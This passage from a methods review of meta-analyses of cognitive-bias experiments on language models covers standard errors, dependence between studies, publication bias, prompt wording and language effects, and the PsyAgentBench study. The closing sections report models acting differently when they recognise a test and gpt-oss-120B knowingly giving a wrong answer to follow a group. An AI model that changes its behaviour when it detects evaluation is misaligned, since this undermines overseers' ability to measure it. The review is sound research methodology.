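The remedy is to use a standard error that includes variation between items. In the earlier example of seven models and five items, treating all the scores as independent reduced the standard error from 0.073 to 0.015. A common-effect meta-analysis that used the smaller value would give the study about 24 times the correct weight. If a paper reports only the call-level standard error, the meta-analyst can calculate the correct one from the raw data or enlarge the reported one using an estimated design effect.

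*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) shows how false precision inflates heterogeneity statistics. It pools 195 accuracy figures for programs that classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. The sampling variance of each figure was 1/(4n + 2), where n is the number of posts classified, so a test on 10,000 posts has a standard error of 0.005 on the transformed scale used in the paper. Q was 518,042 on 194 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to an I² above 99.9%. The formula correctly measures the uncertainty in one program's accuracy on posts like those in one dataset, but it leaves out the variation between datasets, topics and training runs, which is then counted as heterogeneity.

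### Studies that share models and items

The formulas so far assume that the studies are independent. The 195 accuracies came from only 20 papers, each of which contributed between 2 and 39. A three-level model handles this by splitting the heterogeneity in two:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is result i from paper j, μ is the overall average, uⱼ is the deviation from μ shared by all results in paper j, vᵢⱼ is the result's own real deviation within the paper, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. The model applies the reasoning behind the variance formula for a single experiment to a set of papers.

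Rohde and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.020 between papers and 0.008 within them. With these variances, the average would have a standard error of about 0.032 if each paper had contributed about the same number of results. Treating the 195 results as independent would have given 0.012.

Robust variance estimation takes another route. A three-level model needs an assumption about how results from the same paper are related, and papers rarely publish the correlations needed to check it. Researchers often avoid the problem by averaging the results within each paper, but Fisher and Tipton (2015), in *robumeta*, object that this loses information. The robust method keeps every result and applies the clustered standard error described earlier, with papers as the clusters and a weight for each result:

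SE² = m/(m − 1) × Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − mean))² / (Σ w)²

where m is the number of papers and Σ w is the sum of all the weights. This is one simple version, and there are better corrections for small numbers of papers.

Suppose the six invented results came from three papers, with 0.30 and 0.25 in the first, 0.10 and 0.05 in the second, and −0.10 and −0.20 in the third. The robust standard error is then 0.123 instead of 0.079. With three papers, the t multiplier also rises from 2.57 to 4.30. Together these changes make the confidence interval 2.6 times as wide as the Hartung-Knapp interval for six independent studies.

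Vaccaro and colleagues combined the two methods in a three-level model with robust standard errors clustered by experiment. As a check, they also clustered by paper. The choice matters because results that are related to each other have to be in the same cluster. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), another automated system, lists results from one paper on vaccination messages under two study numbers. That may be correct if the paper reports two experiments, but clustering by study number would treat the two sets of results as unrelated even if both experiments used the same model.

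This problem is harder in research on cognitive bias, because results from different papers can be dependent. Kraishan's study and *CogBias* both took items from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. If the shared anchoring items produce unusually large shifts, all three papers will report large shifts, and clustering by paper will treat these as three independent confirmations. Results are also dependent when papers test the same popular models. A paper can share items with one group of papers and models with another, so the results do not nest neatly into three levels.

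A suitable statistical model would include separate terms for the language model and the item set, which requires papers to report results for each combination of the two. A simpler option is to cluster all papers that share items, though this might leave very few clusters. Neither method can create independent evidence where researchers have mostly reused one set of templates.

### Missing studies and selected settings

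Meta-analysts can pool only the results they find. If journals or researchers prefer significant results, the published studies will overstate the effect, and averaging more of them will make the estimate more precise without correcting the overstatement.

The standard check for missing studies is a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Precise studies should cluster near the average, and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with weak effects are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by measuring whether effects grow with their standard errors. Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme small studies until the plot is symmetrical and estimates its centre. It then restores those studies, adds an invented mirror image of each, and recalculates the average.

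An older edition of the Cochrane handbook warns against equating an asymmetrical funnel plot with publication bias, since small studies can have larger effects for other reasons. Egger's test and trim-and-fill can also disagree. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI outperformed people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.53). Egger's test was significant (p < 0.001), with larger effects in smaller experiments, but trim-and-fill added no studies. The researchers reasonably conclude that these results do not settle whether there is publication bias.

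These checks are even weaker for experiments on models. A funnel plot relies on unpublished studies being mostly small, because a researcher who has paid for thousands of participants will probably publish whatever the result. But an experiment with 50,000 model calls may cost so little that a researcher can easily abandon it. In the six-study example, every standard error is 0.05, so the plot has no funnel shape, and neither check could detect missing studies even if 20 null results had gone unpublished.

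Selection within a study is probably the greater danger. A researcher can quickly try several combinations of model, wording and temperature and report only the one that shows an effect. Suppose a bias is zero on average but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10. Someone who tries ten wordings and reports the largest effect will report about 0.15 on average. Calling the model more times will not correct this, because the effect of that wording is real.

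If every study in a meta-analysis reported only the largest of ten effects, the pooled estimate would be about 0.15. The studies would also agree more closely, because the largest of ten effects varies less from study to study than a single effect does (a standard deviation of about 0.06 instead of 0.10). The meta-analysis would then show high agreement and a symmetrical funnel plot even though the true average effect is zero. Selection can also exaggerate heterogeneity. If researchers consider both strong human-like biases and striking reversals more publishable than small effects, the studies may appear to disagree more than they should while their average stays roughly right.

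*ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, presents a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, including results that went unreported because of their size or direction. In experiments on models, a meta-analyst can sometimes fill the gap, which a medical reviewer cannot do. If a paper reports results for three of the eight models its authors had access to, anyone can run the published prompts on the other five, as long as the developers still offer those models.

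### The persuasion meta-analysis

Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 effects from seven papers, with 17,422 participants in total. The average Hedges' g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093 and an I² of 76%. Positive values mean the model was more persuasive than the human writer. The standard deviations here describe differences between people, so g has its ordinary meaning.

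The confidence interval makes an average advantage of more than about 0.1 for either side unlikely, but it does not show that models and people are equally persuasive in every setting. The paper reports no prediction interval. Its I² and sample sizes imply a τ of about 0.10, assuming the two groups in each comparison were equally large, which gives a prediction interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.25. The true effect in a new study could therefore be an advantage for either the model or the human writer that is small by the usual conventions for g.

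Five of the seven papers contributed two effects each, and the analysis treated all 12 effects as independent. Each effect came from a separate experiment, which removes the most obvious overlap. But experiments in one paper usually share a research team, a topic and a model. A three-level or robust analysis would probably have given a somewhat wider interval. The published interval already includes zero, so the main conclusion would be the same.

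To check whether a single result was responsible for the average, Hölbling and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different effect each time. Leaving out one of the effects lowered the average noticeably, but the average was not significantly different from zero in any of the 12 analyses. When they used only the nine effects from peer-reviewed papers, the average was 0.046, with an interval from −0.052 to 0.145.

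Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues attribute the first result to the small number of studies and their heterogeneity, and conclude from the second that the risk of publication bias is low. That conclusion is too reassuring, since Vaccaro and colleagues found the same combination in a much larger set of studies and left the question open. Hölbling and colleagues also excluded four papers for lack of statistics, which is a large gap when only seven were included. They wrote to the papers' authors but did not get enough information to use them.

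The moderator analysis shows that a good fit can mean little. When tested separately, the type of model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic were all non-significant. When tested together, they explained 82% of the between-study variance, and every coefficient became significant. The estimated disadvantage of single messages grew from 0.05 to 0.49, and the estimate for GPT-3 models changed from slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models to significantly more persuasive.

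Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. Their regression fits six coefficients to 12 effects, which cover only seven combinations of model, format and topic. All the Claude studies used conversations and all the GPT-3 studies used single messages, so only the GPT-4 studies can separate the effect of format from that of model. Those studies come from two papers, one with conversations about politics and one with single messages about health. The estimate of 0.49 therefore depends on comparing two papers that also differ in topic, with a correction for topic estimated from studies of other models.

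## How prompt wording, length and language change the result

Two studies that test the same model for the same bias can still differ in the question's wording, the amount of text around it and its language. Researchers often call the effects of all three "prompt sensitivity", but separating them helps because each needs its own control.

| Change to the prompt | Example | What may change along with it |
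|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How heavy is a pelican?" becomes "What does a pelican weigh?" | The meaning, if the rewording is loose |
| Option order | The cheapest option moves from first to last | The number or letter that stands for each option |
| Detail | The prompt describes the company's market | Length and relevant information |
| Length | The prompt gains a sentence about the office | The distance between the facts and the question |
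| Added instruction | "Be objective" | Length, and what the model thinks the task is |
| Earlier turns | A user's message comes before the question | Length, information and format |
| Language | The question is in Hebrew | Wording, number of tokens and sometimes the correct answer |

### Paraphrases and option order

Paraphrasing a question should not change its correct answer, but this is hard to guarantee. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare two things by size, checks whether a model gives the same number for three paraphrases of a question and makes the same choice across paraphrases of a comparison. It also checks whether accuracy changes when the question asks for the smaller thing instead of the larger one. This change reverses the correct answer, so it must be scored differently from a paraphrase.

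*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that different answers to two paraphrases are no evidence that the model has failed if people could fairly read the paraphrases differently. The paper therefore tests negation, where the researcher can say in advance how the answers should relate. For example, a model that calls an action acceptable should reject the statement that it is unacceptable.

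A framing experiment is a paraphrase test in which psychologists have predicted which way the answer will move. It needs ordinary paraphrases as a comparison. If replacing "save" with "rescue" changes a model's choice as often as replacing lives saved with lives lost, the model is unstable, and its framing score is weak evidence of a framing effect.

Option order can have a large effect. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues asked models to choose between two items, then swapped their order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. On a set of opinion questions, the three models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. The swap is the better test of order effects because the first option in an opinion question may be the more popular one.

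A model's preference for the first option can hide a bias or look like one. If a model nearly always picks the first item on a scale, an anchor can't change its answer much. Using the same order in the control and treatment prompts prevents the order from causing a shift between them, and running every item in both orders shows whether the shift depends on the order.

### Five levels of detail

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) reported the largest experiment on prompt detail in *The Bias is in the Details*. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, 20 to 40 for each of eight biases. A program filled in each template in 25 ways and produced five versions of every result, making 27,500 prompts. They ran these on 45 models, 20 of them at four temperatures, and collected about 2.89 million answers.

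The shortest prompt, Level 1, contains little more than the question. Level 2 adds basic context and states clearly what the model should do. Level 3 lists the steps, and Level 4 describes a good answer. Level 5 adds true background information, as if a search tool had retrieved it.

There is no control prompt of the kind described so far. A program identifies which option each answer supports, and the score is the share of answers that fit the bias. Averaged over the eight biases, this share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model in its family.

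These rates measure how often answers count as biased, not shifts, so guessing can produce a high rate. In one of the paper's examples, people start laughing when someone enters a room, and the model is asked whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that picked at random would look biased two-thirds of the time. Answers unrelated to the question lower the rate because they count as unbiased.

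The next table gives the share of biased answers at each level, averaged over the models.

| Bias | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 38.9% | 35.1% | 37.5% | 37.9% | 35.7% |
| Availability | 27.8% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 12.9% | 13.4% |
| Confirmation | 13.0% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Framing | 52.7% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Interpretation | 44.5% | 38.9% | 39.5% | 34.9% | 36.0% |
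| Overattribution | 33.3% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Prospect theory | 45.8% | 41.0% | 40.1% | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| Representativeness | 55.8% | 60.4% | 49.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

According to the abstract, more detail in the prompt reduces most biases by up to 14.9% and worsens overattribution (the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook their situation) by up to 8.8%. Both figures are percentage points. Availability bias (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) had the 14.9-point drop, falling by more than half from 27.8% to 12.9%.

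The 8.8 figure seems to be a mistake. Overattribution rose by 8.2 points at Level 2 and 14.4 points at Level 3. The 8.8-point change in the results is the improvement in framing between Levels 1 and 3. The harm from added detail was therefore almost as large as the greatest benefit.

The levels also differed in more than detail. Levels 3 and 4 often told the model to consider each option carefully and asked for an "objective", "accurate" or "fair" answer. Availability bias had already fallen by 9.9 points at Level 2, before these instructions appeared, so context or a clearer question probably accounted for most of that drop. Representativeness bias, which includes judging people by stereotypes, got worse at Level 2 and improved only at Level 3. Because several things changed between levels, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

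The number of answers also makes the results look more certain than they are. Overattribution has only 20 scenarios, and filling their gaps in 25 ways does not make 500 independent scenarios. If the change between two levels has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, the standard error of the average change is about 4.5 points. The rise at Level 2 would then be 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the rise at Level 3 would be 3.2.

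The headline result on model size has a similar problem. The abstract says that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says "by up to 39.5%". The number is the gap between the highest and lowest model averages, 57.3% and 17.8%, not a share of cases. It also does not isolate the effect of size, because the comparison includes o4-mini, a reasoning model from another company, and OpenAI has not published its size.

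Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Across all the models, size explained about 20% of the variance in resistance to interpretation bias, but less than 1% for representativeness.

Knipper and colleagues advise users to ask "How much Y should I get?" instead of "Do I need more than X of Y?" This is sensible, but it works by removing the anchor, which turns a treatment prompt into a control prompt and leaves the model just as prone to anchoring.

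### Why length is confounded with content

In most experiments, the treatment prompt is longer than the control prompt because it adds the text meant to cause the bias. For example, only the treatment version of the benchmark's telecommunications item asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the answer changes, the cause might be the number, the extra question or the additional text between the scenario and the options. As *Anchors in the Machine* points out, comparing answers does not measure how much each part of the prompt contributes.

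Extra text usually adds information as well as length. A sunk-cost prompt that mentions $9 million of past spending also suggests that the project is serious and well advanced. Those are reasonable grounds for continuing, and the control prompt lacks them.

*Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, 2026) uses 937 yes-or-no questions to test two ways of adding text that pushes a model towards a wrong answer, for example by appealing to what most people think. The first adds a sentence to the question. The second adds a follow-up message after the model has answered, prompting it to reconsider. In the second set-up, the model might change its answer merely because someone questioned it, so a neutral request to reconsider would be a better comparison than the original question.

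Some paradigms avoid most of the problem because their prompts are almost the same length. This is true of prompts with anchors of 10 and 65, and of the two versions of the disease problem. Sunk cost is the hardest of the three main biases to test this way, though a researcher could keep the project's progress fixed and compare a small past expense with a large one.

### Separating a message from its content

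Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, study what happens when a user's message comes before the decision. They run every item under three conditions: with no earlier message, with a neutral one, and with one in which the user shows a cognitive bias. In each condition, the model answers both the control and treatment versions of the item, so each condition has its own bias score. If |m₀|, |mₙ| and |m_b| are the magnitudes of the three scores, then

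presence effect = |mₙ| − |m₀|

content effect = |m_b| − |mₙ|

total effect = |m_b| − |m₀| = presence effect + content effect

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average magnitude was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 with a neutral one and 0.401 with a biased one. Adding a neutral message therefore raised the magnitude by 0.086 (the presence effect), and replacing it with a biased one lowered it by 0.035 (the content effect), for a total effect of +0.051. Without the neutral condition, researchers would have found only the total effect and probably concluded that the user's bias had spread to the model.

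The items cover nine biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The researchers used 300 scenarios for each combination of a bias in the item and a bias in the user's message, for a total of 24,300 biased messages. A language model wrote the messages, and three models checked that each biased message sounded natural and showed the intended bias more clearly than any other bias.

| Model | Magnitude with no message | Presence effect | Content effect | Total effect |
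|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | +0.086 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | +0.061 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | +0.058 | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | +0.052 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | +0.025 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | +0.019 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

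The presence effect was positive in seven of the eight models. The content effect was significantly negative in five, close to zero in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and positive in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that training makes most models resist a bias that a user states openly. They attribute the opposite pattern in Claude to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, but this is a guess because the experiment included only one model trained that way.

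A user message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, made a model no more prone to that bias than a message that showed a different one. The result depended more on which bias the item tested. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or how much it will cost, increased in all eight models.

The researchers conclude that tests without an earlier message underestimate bias in conversation. This conclusion may be too strong, because all three effects are measured as magnitudes, which also rise when a model's choices become more random. Signed scores would show whether the answers moved in the same direction as people's answers do.

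The score has two definitions, which adds to the doubt because they would not generally give the same number. The main text defines it as a ratio based on the control and treatment answers, but an appendix assigns 0, 0.5 or 1 to a single choice.

The significance tests are a smaller concern. Up to nine rows share the same neutral message, so the rows are not independent. But the presence effect for Llama 3.1 8B is 13.3 standard errors from zero, and it would still be 4.4 if the nine rows sharing a message were exact copies of one another.

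### What a length-matched control can isolate

The neutral message is a useful control, but it adds both length and a conversational format. To separate their effects, a researcher could put the same neutral text inside the message that asks the question. This version would use the same words as the original neutral condition and differ only in format.

The content effect has a similar weakness, because neutral and biased messages may differ in length. Weerasekara and colleagues matched messages on word count, sentiment, assertiveness and emotional intensity only when comparing users who showed the same bias as the item with users who showed a different one.

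A length-matched control adds a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens as the treatment sentence. Suppose a model allocates 40% of a budget in the plain control, 44% when the prompt includes a neutral sentence and 50% when it includes an anchoring question of the same length. The shift is 10 points relative to the plain control and 6 relative to the length-matched control. The 6-point shift is the better estimate of the anchoring question's effect beyond that of adding a sentence.

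The other 4 points are harder to interpret because they are the effect of that particular sentence, which has a meaning as well as a length. A sentence about the company may seem relevant to the budget, while a sentence about the weather may make the question look like a puzzle with a distraction in it. Random characters would avoid both problems but would make the prompt look damaged. Estimating the effect of length itself requires testing several unrelated sentences at each of several lengths.

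The best neutral sentence depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. If the sentence contains no number, the researcher can't tell whether any number, even a year or a room number, would have moved the answer. Including an unrelated number rules out that explanation. Comparing a low anchor with a high one controls for more, because both prompts contain the same question and differ only in the size of the number.

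Prompts matched for token count in one model may not match in another, because models divide text into tokens differently. Matching also does not stop a model from treating the anchor as a hint.

### Instructions that are meant to reduce bias

Adding an instruction is the most common attempt at a remedy, and *CogBias* shows that its effect depends on the bias. The biased condition contained only the feature meant to cause the bias. The other condition added an instruction such as "Think carefully and base your decision only on objective facts". Huang and colleagues report the difference between the two for four groups of biases:

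| Group | Measure | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Response (preferring options by position) | Position independence | +40.5 |
| Social (relying on stereotypes) | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Information processing (choices that depend on order) | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Judgment (including anchoring and sunk cost) | Accuracy | −4.4 |

The researchers conclude that instructions work well against response biases but worsen judgment biases. The difference in direction is interesting, but both numbers are somewhat misleading.

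Position independence is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of answers that pick the first option. It reaches its maximum of 1 when a model picks the first option half the time, but chance would give 36.8% on these questions, so a model with no position preference would score only 0.74. If the improvement started from the usual rate of 78%, it brought the rate down to either 58% or 42%, which give the same score. Either would be progress, but both are still above chance.

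For the judgment group, an answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's own answer to the control prompt. An instruction to be careful might lead a model to allocate less money whether or not there is an anchor. If the control prompt lacked that instruction, the answers would match less often even though the anchor had no more influence than before. To test whether the instruction reduces bias, researchers need to add it to both the control and treatment prompts and see whether the difference between the answers shrinks.

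In the same study, an instruction misled the researchers. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a biased or a debiased prompt. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but it did almost as well in the model's earliest layers, which do little processing of meaning. The researchers realised it was detecting whether the instruction was present.

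They then gave both prompts instructions with the same structure, one encouraging the model to rely on a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. The classifier was still right 97.8% of the time on average. The mere presence of an instruction can't explain this accuracy, but the two instructions still have opposite meanings, so the classifier may be detecting which one the model has read, which is not necessarily a bias.

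The position of an added instruction can also matter. *Framing Matters* (2026) placed the same instruction before the question, after it or in the system prompt, a separate block of text that sets a model's general behaviour. Putting it in the system prompt made some models less sensitive to framing, but no position worked for all models and all types of framing. When the framing was a vivid story, putting the instruction before or after the question made Mistral's answers less stable.

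### The same questions in three languages

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered three questions in English, Hebrew and Russian. Two were about availability. One asked whether "yes" or "no" is more common, and the other whether R is more often the first or the third letter of a word. The third question was a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle psychologists use to test for confirmation bias. It asked which airline passengers an agent must check to enforce a rule about passports.

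Each model answered each question 58 times in English, 58 times in Hebrew and 53 times in Russian, to match the number of human participants. These are the percentages of correct answers, calculated from the published counts:

| Question | Language | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | English | 28% | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| | Hebrew | 67% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
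| | Russian | 19% | 92% | 100% | 30% |
| Position of R | English | 24% | 59% | 72% | 95% |
| | Hebrew | 24% | 71% | 72% | 100% |
| | Russian | 36% | 94% | 43% | 70% |
| Passport rule | English | 19% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| | Hebrew | 29% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| | Russian | 49% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

The differences are large, and no language was best for every model and question. But the correct answer to the first question depends on the language, because the word for "no" is more common than the word for "yes" in English and Hebrew, and less common in Russian. A model that always answered "yes", whatever the language, would score 0% in English and Hebrew and 100% in Russian.

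Even a faithful translation can change how hard a question is. In one question, the Hebrew word for "no" also means "not", which makes the word very common and the question easier. People's accuracy rose from 28% in English to 67% in Hebrew, so much of the difference between the languages probably comes from the words themselves.

The passport question seems to be better evidence, since its logic is the same in every language. GPT-4o's score fell from 84% in English to 45% in Russian. Translation could still explain the drop, because the ordinary Russian word for a passport also covers the identity document that Russians use on domestic flights, so an imprecise translation could make it reasonable to check an extra passenger. But Claude and Gemini answered perfectly in Russian, and people did better in Russian than in English.

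Two bilingual researchers translated the questions independently, and a third person translated them back into English. But each question had only one prompt in each language, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it difficult to separate the effect of language from the effects of translation errors and particular wording.

Unlike the human participants, the models were also instructed to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles and psychological tests.

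Two months after the study was published, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) issued *Correction*, which fixed several sentences that had swapped English with Russian or "better" with "worse". For example, they had originally written that ChatGPT did better in English than in Russian on the yes-or-no question, although the counts were 2 of 58 in English and 49 of 53 in Russian. Grander and colleagues say the errors did not affect the study's outcome, and the published counts agree with the corrected sentences about which language was better.

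Parts of the corrected text still disagree with the counts. The text reports a significant difference (p = 0.001) between ChatGPT's results in English and Hebrew on the letter question, but the counts were 34 and 41 of 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17 before any adjustment for multiple tests). The correction also does not mention the claim that Gemini and the human participants did equally well on the English version, where the counts were 55 and 14 of 58. A meta-analysis that includes this study should start from the counts.

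### Recording prompts in a pooled analysis

A meta-analyst needs to know whether a feature differs between the control and treatment prompts or only between studies. If every treatment prompt is 40 tokens longer than its control, the measured effect in each study includes any effect of the extra length. If both prompts in one study are in Hebrew and both prompts in another are in English, language is a possible moderator. A single column headed "prompt length" or "instructions" would hide this distinction, so the analyst should describe the control and treatment prompts separately.

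For each prompt, the useful details are:

- an identifier for the exact wording, and for the translation if there is one
- the language and how the researchers checked the translation
- the order of the options, and whether the study also ran the reverse order
- the number of tokens, and what relevant information the text adds
- any added instruction, word for word, and its position
- the number of earlier turns, what they contained and whether the model wrote any of them

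The analyst should also record whether the prompt names the experiment and how much the model reasons before it answers, since both can change the result.

The dataset should have a separate entry for each combination of model, wording and language. If a paper reports only an average over three paraphrases, readers can't see how much the results differ between them. The prompts and raw answers are often available online, and the analyst can then calculate the differences from those.

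Prompt features can still be confounded even when studies record them well. Sunk-cost prompts tend to add more text than anchoring prompts, so a meta-regression on length across both would partly compare the two biases. Comparisons within a single study, such as those in the three-condition design, avoid this.

Records are least helpful for measuring the effect of wording. Most studies, unlike Pagliaro's, use only one wording for each paradigm, so their data can't be used to separate the effect of the wording from the rest of the result.

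If each study uses only one wording, pooling alone cannot separate the effect of wording from the effects of differences between models, items and research teams, because all of these contribute to the between-study variance. In the invented example of six anchoring studies, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.19. The six results would look the same whether wording accounted for all of that variation or none of it.

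Testing two wordings per study would be enough to start separating the effect of wording from other differences between studies. To estimate the variance due to wording, the analyst would square the difference between each study's two results, take half the average of these squares, and subtract the average sampling variance of a single result. If the corresponding standard deviation were 0.15, wording would explain about 62% of the variance in anchoring results between the six studies.

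## When the model recognises the experiment

People who work out what an experiment is about may try to be good participants or deliberately resist. Psychologists call this a demand effect and try to prevent it by blinding participants to the design or hypothesis. Blinding is harder with language models because their training data describe the classic experiments and their results. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) warned that a model may simply repeat those results. To avoid this, it tried new material, such as an obedience scenario similar to Milgram's electric shock experiment.

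### Naming, inference, recall and test awareness

"The model knew it was a test" can mean four different things. Naming means that the prompt identifies the experiment, for example as a study of anchoring. Inference means that the model identifies the experiment from the material, such as a problem about a disease, 600 people and two programmes. Recall means that the model reproduces a published result or a known answer, which is possible when its training data is contaminated. Recall does not require inference, because a model can complete a familiar problem in the familiar way without identifying it as an experiment. General test awareness means that the model recognises that it is being tested but does not know which test it is.

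Each of these could push a measured bias in any direction.

| | Could raise the bias | Could lower it | Could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The model takes "conformity study" as a request to conform | It discounts the feature that the name points to | It discounts the feature too heavily |
| Inference | It answers as a typical participant would | It gives the answer that textbooks call rational | It avoids the textbook mistake by making the opposite one |
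| Recall | It repeats what most participants chose | It repeats the correct answer, whatever the anchor | It attaches a published result to the wrong version of the item |
| Test awareness | It takes less care because nothing real is at stake | It checks its answer more carefully | It becomes suspicious of the treatment prompt only |

A bias score is the difference between a model's answers to the control and treatment prompts, so recognising the experiment changes the score only if it affects the two answers differently. Suppose an anchor raises the model's answer by one point on a seven-point scale, giving a signed bias score of 0.17. If both prompts look like tests and the model lowers both answers by 1.5 points, the score stays at 0.17. But an out-of-place number could make only the treatment prompt look like a test. If the model lowers only that answer by 1.5 points, the score falls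 to −0.08, making the bias appear reversed.

### PsyAgentBench

Bose designed PsyAgentBench to separate the effect of naming an experiment from the effect of familiar content. Each experiment runs with and without its name in the prompt, and with either the textbook task or a task of the same structure about invented things. For example, a fictional logistics failure replaces the disease outbreak, and strings of invented symbols replace the lines in a test of conformity. Each combination runs with no persona, with a warm and cooperative persona, and with a sceptical and independent-minded one. Each experiment therefore has 12 conditions, most with 120 to 160 usable answers. All runs use a temperature of 0.7.

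The conformity task comes from Solomon Asch, who asked people to pick the line that matched a reference line after several of his collaborators had given the same wrong answer. People followed the group in roughly 37% of trials. In PsyAgentBench, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a transcript before the model responds.

These are the results without a persona. Conformity is the share of answers that followed the group. The framing effect is the difference between the gain and loss versions in the share of answers that chose the sure option. The sunk cost effect is how much past spending changed the share of answers that chose to continue.

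| Experiment | Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Conformity | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Conformity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Framing | gpt-oss-120B | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring index | gpt-oss-120B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
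| Sunk cost | gpt-oss-120B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Naming the experiment greatly affected conformity in gpt-oss-120B but had no effect in the two Llama models. gpt-oss-120B's 83.3% conformity rate was more than twice the human rate. When it conformed, it typically stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway, so it had not misjudged the lines.

The persona results give some evidence of recall. With the warm persona and the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with invented symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the rates were 96.7% and 85.8%. Bose cautions that the Llama models made more mistakes with the invented symbols even without a group. But a harder task should give a model more reason to follow others, so difficulty does not easily explain why conformity fell.

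The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Otherwise, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time in both the gain and loss versions. When the experiment was named, the model chose the sure option in 99.4% of answers about gains and 37.5% of answers about losses. The effect was larger for the invented scenario than for the disease problem, which is hard to explain by recall of the published percentages. The model might instead have learned the general pattern that people in framing experiments avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

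The framing effect may be near zero without the name because the model does not respond to framing. Alternatively, the model may recognise the experiment from the disease problem and answer consistently because it has learned that the two versions are equivalent. The invented scenario favours the first, simpler explanation, since it was less recognisable and the effect was still near zero.

Anchoring depended on whether the model already knew the answer, and hardly at all on naming. Bose acknowledges that relying on the anchor may be reasonable when the prompt gives no other information about an invented quantity, so the high index is weak evidence of bias. A closer comparison with people would need questions that the model can partly answer.

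The sunk cost effect was absent in all 12 conditions, with no difference larger than 0.019. However, the prompts almost gave the answer away by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. The result shows that past spending did not override explicit advice to stop, but a manager asking about a failing project may not include that advice.

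The fifth experiment was the test of favouritism whose scores are hard to interpret because of uneven refusals.

### How far these results generalise

Four of the five experiments used only gpt-oss-120B. The fifth, on conformity, used three models, and without a persona, naming the experiment made a difference in only one of them. This is too little evidence to conclude that language models in general show framing effects only when the prompt names the experiment.

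The comparison between textbook and invented content is even weaker, because each type had only one scenario. The increase in framing from 0.62 to 0.79 could be specific to the logistics story, no matter how many calls were made.

"Invented" also means only that the material was new when Bose wrote it. Nobody but a model's developers can check its training data, and later models may train on PsyAgentBench's released materials. A replication in 2027 would need new scenarios to make the same comparison.

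### When the name acts as an instruction

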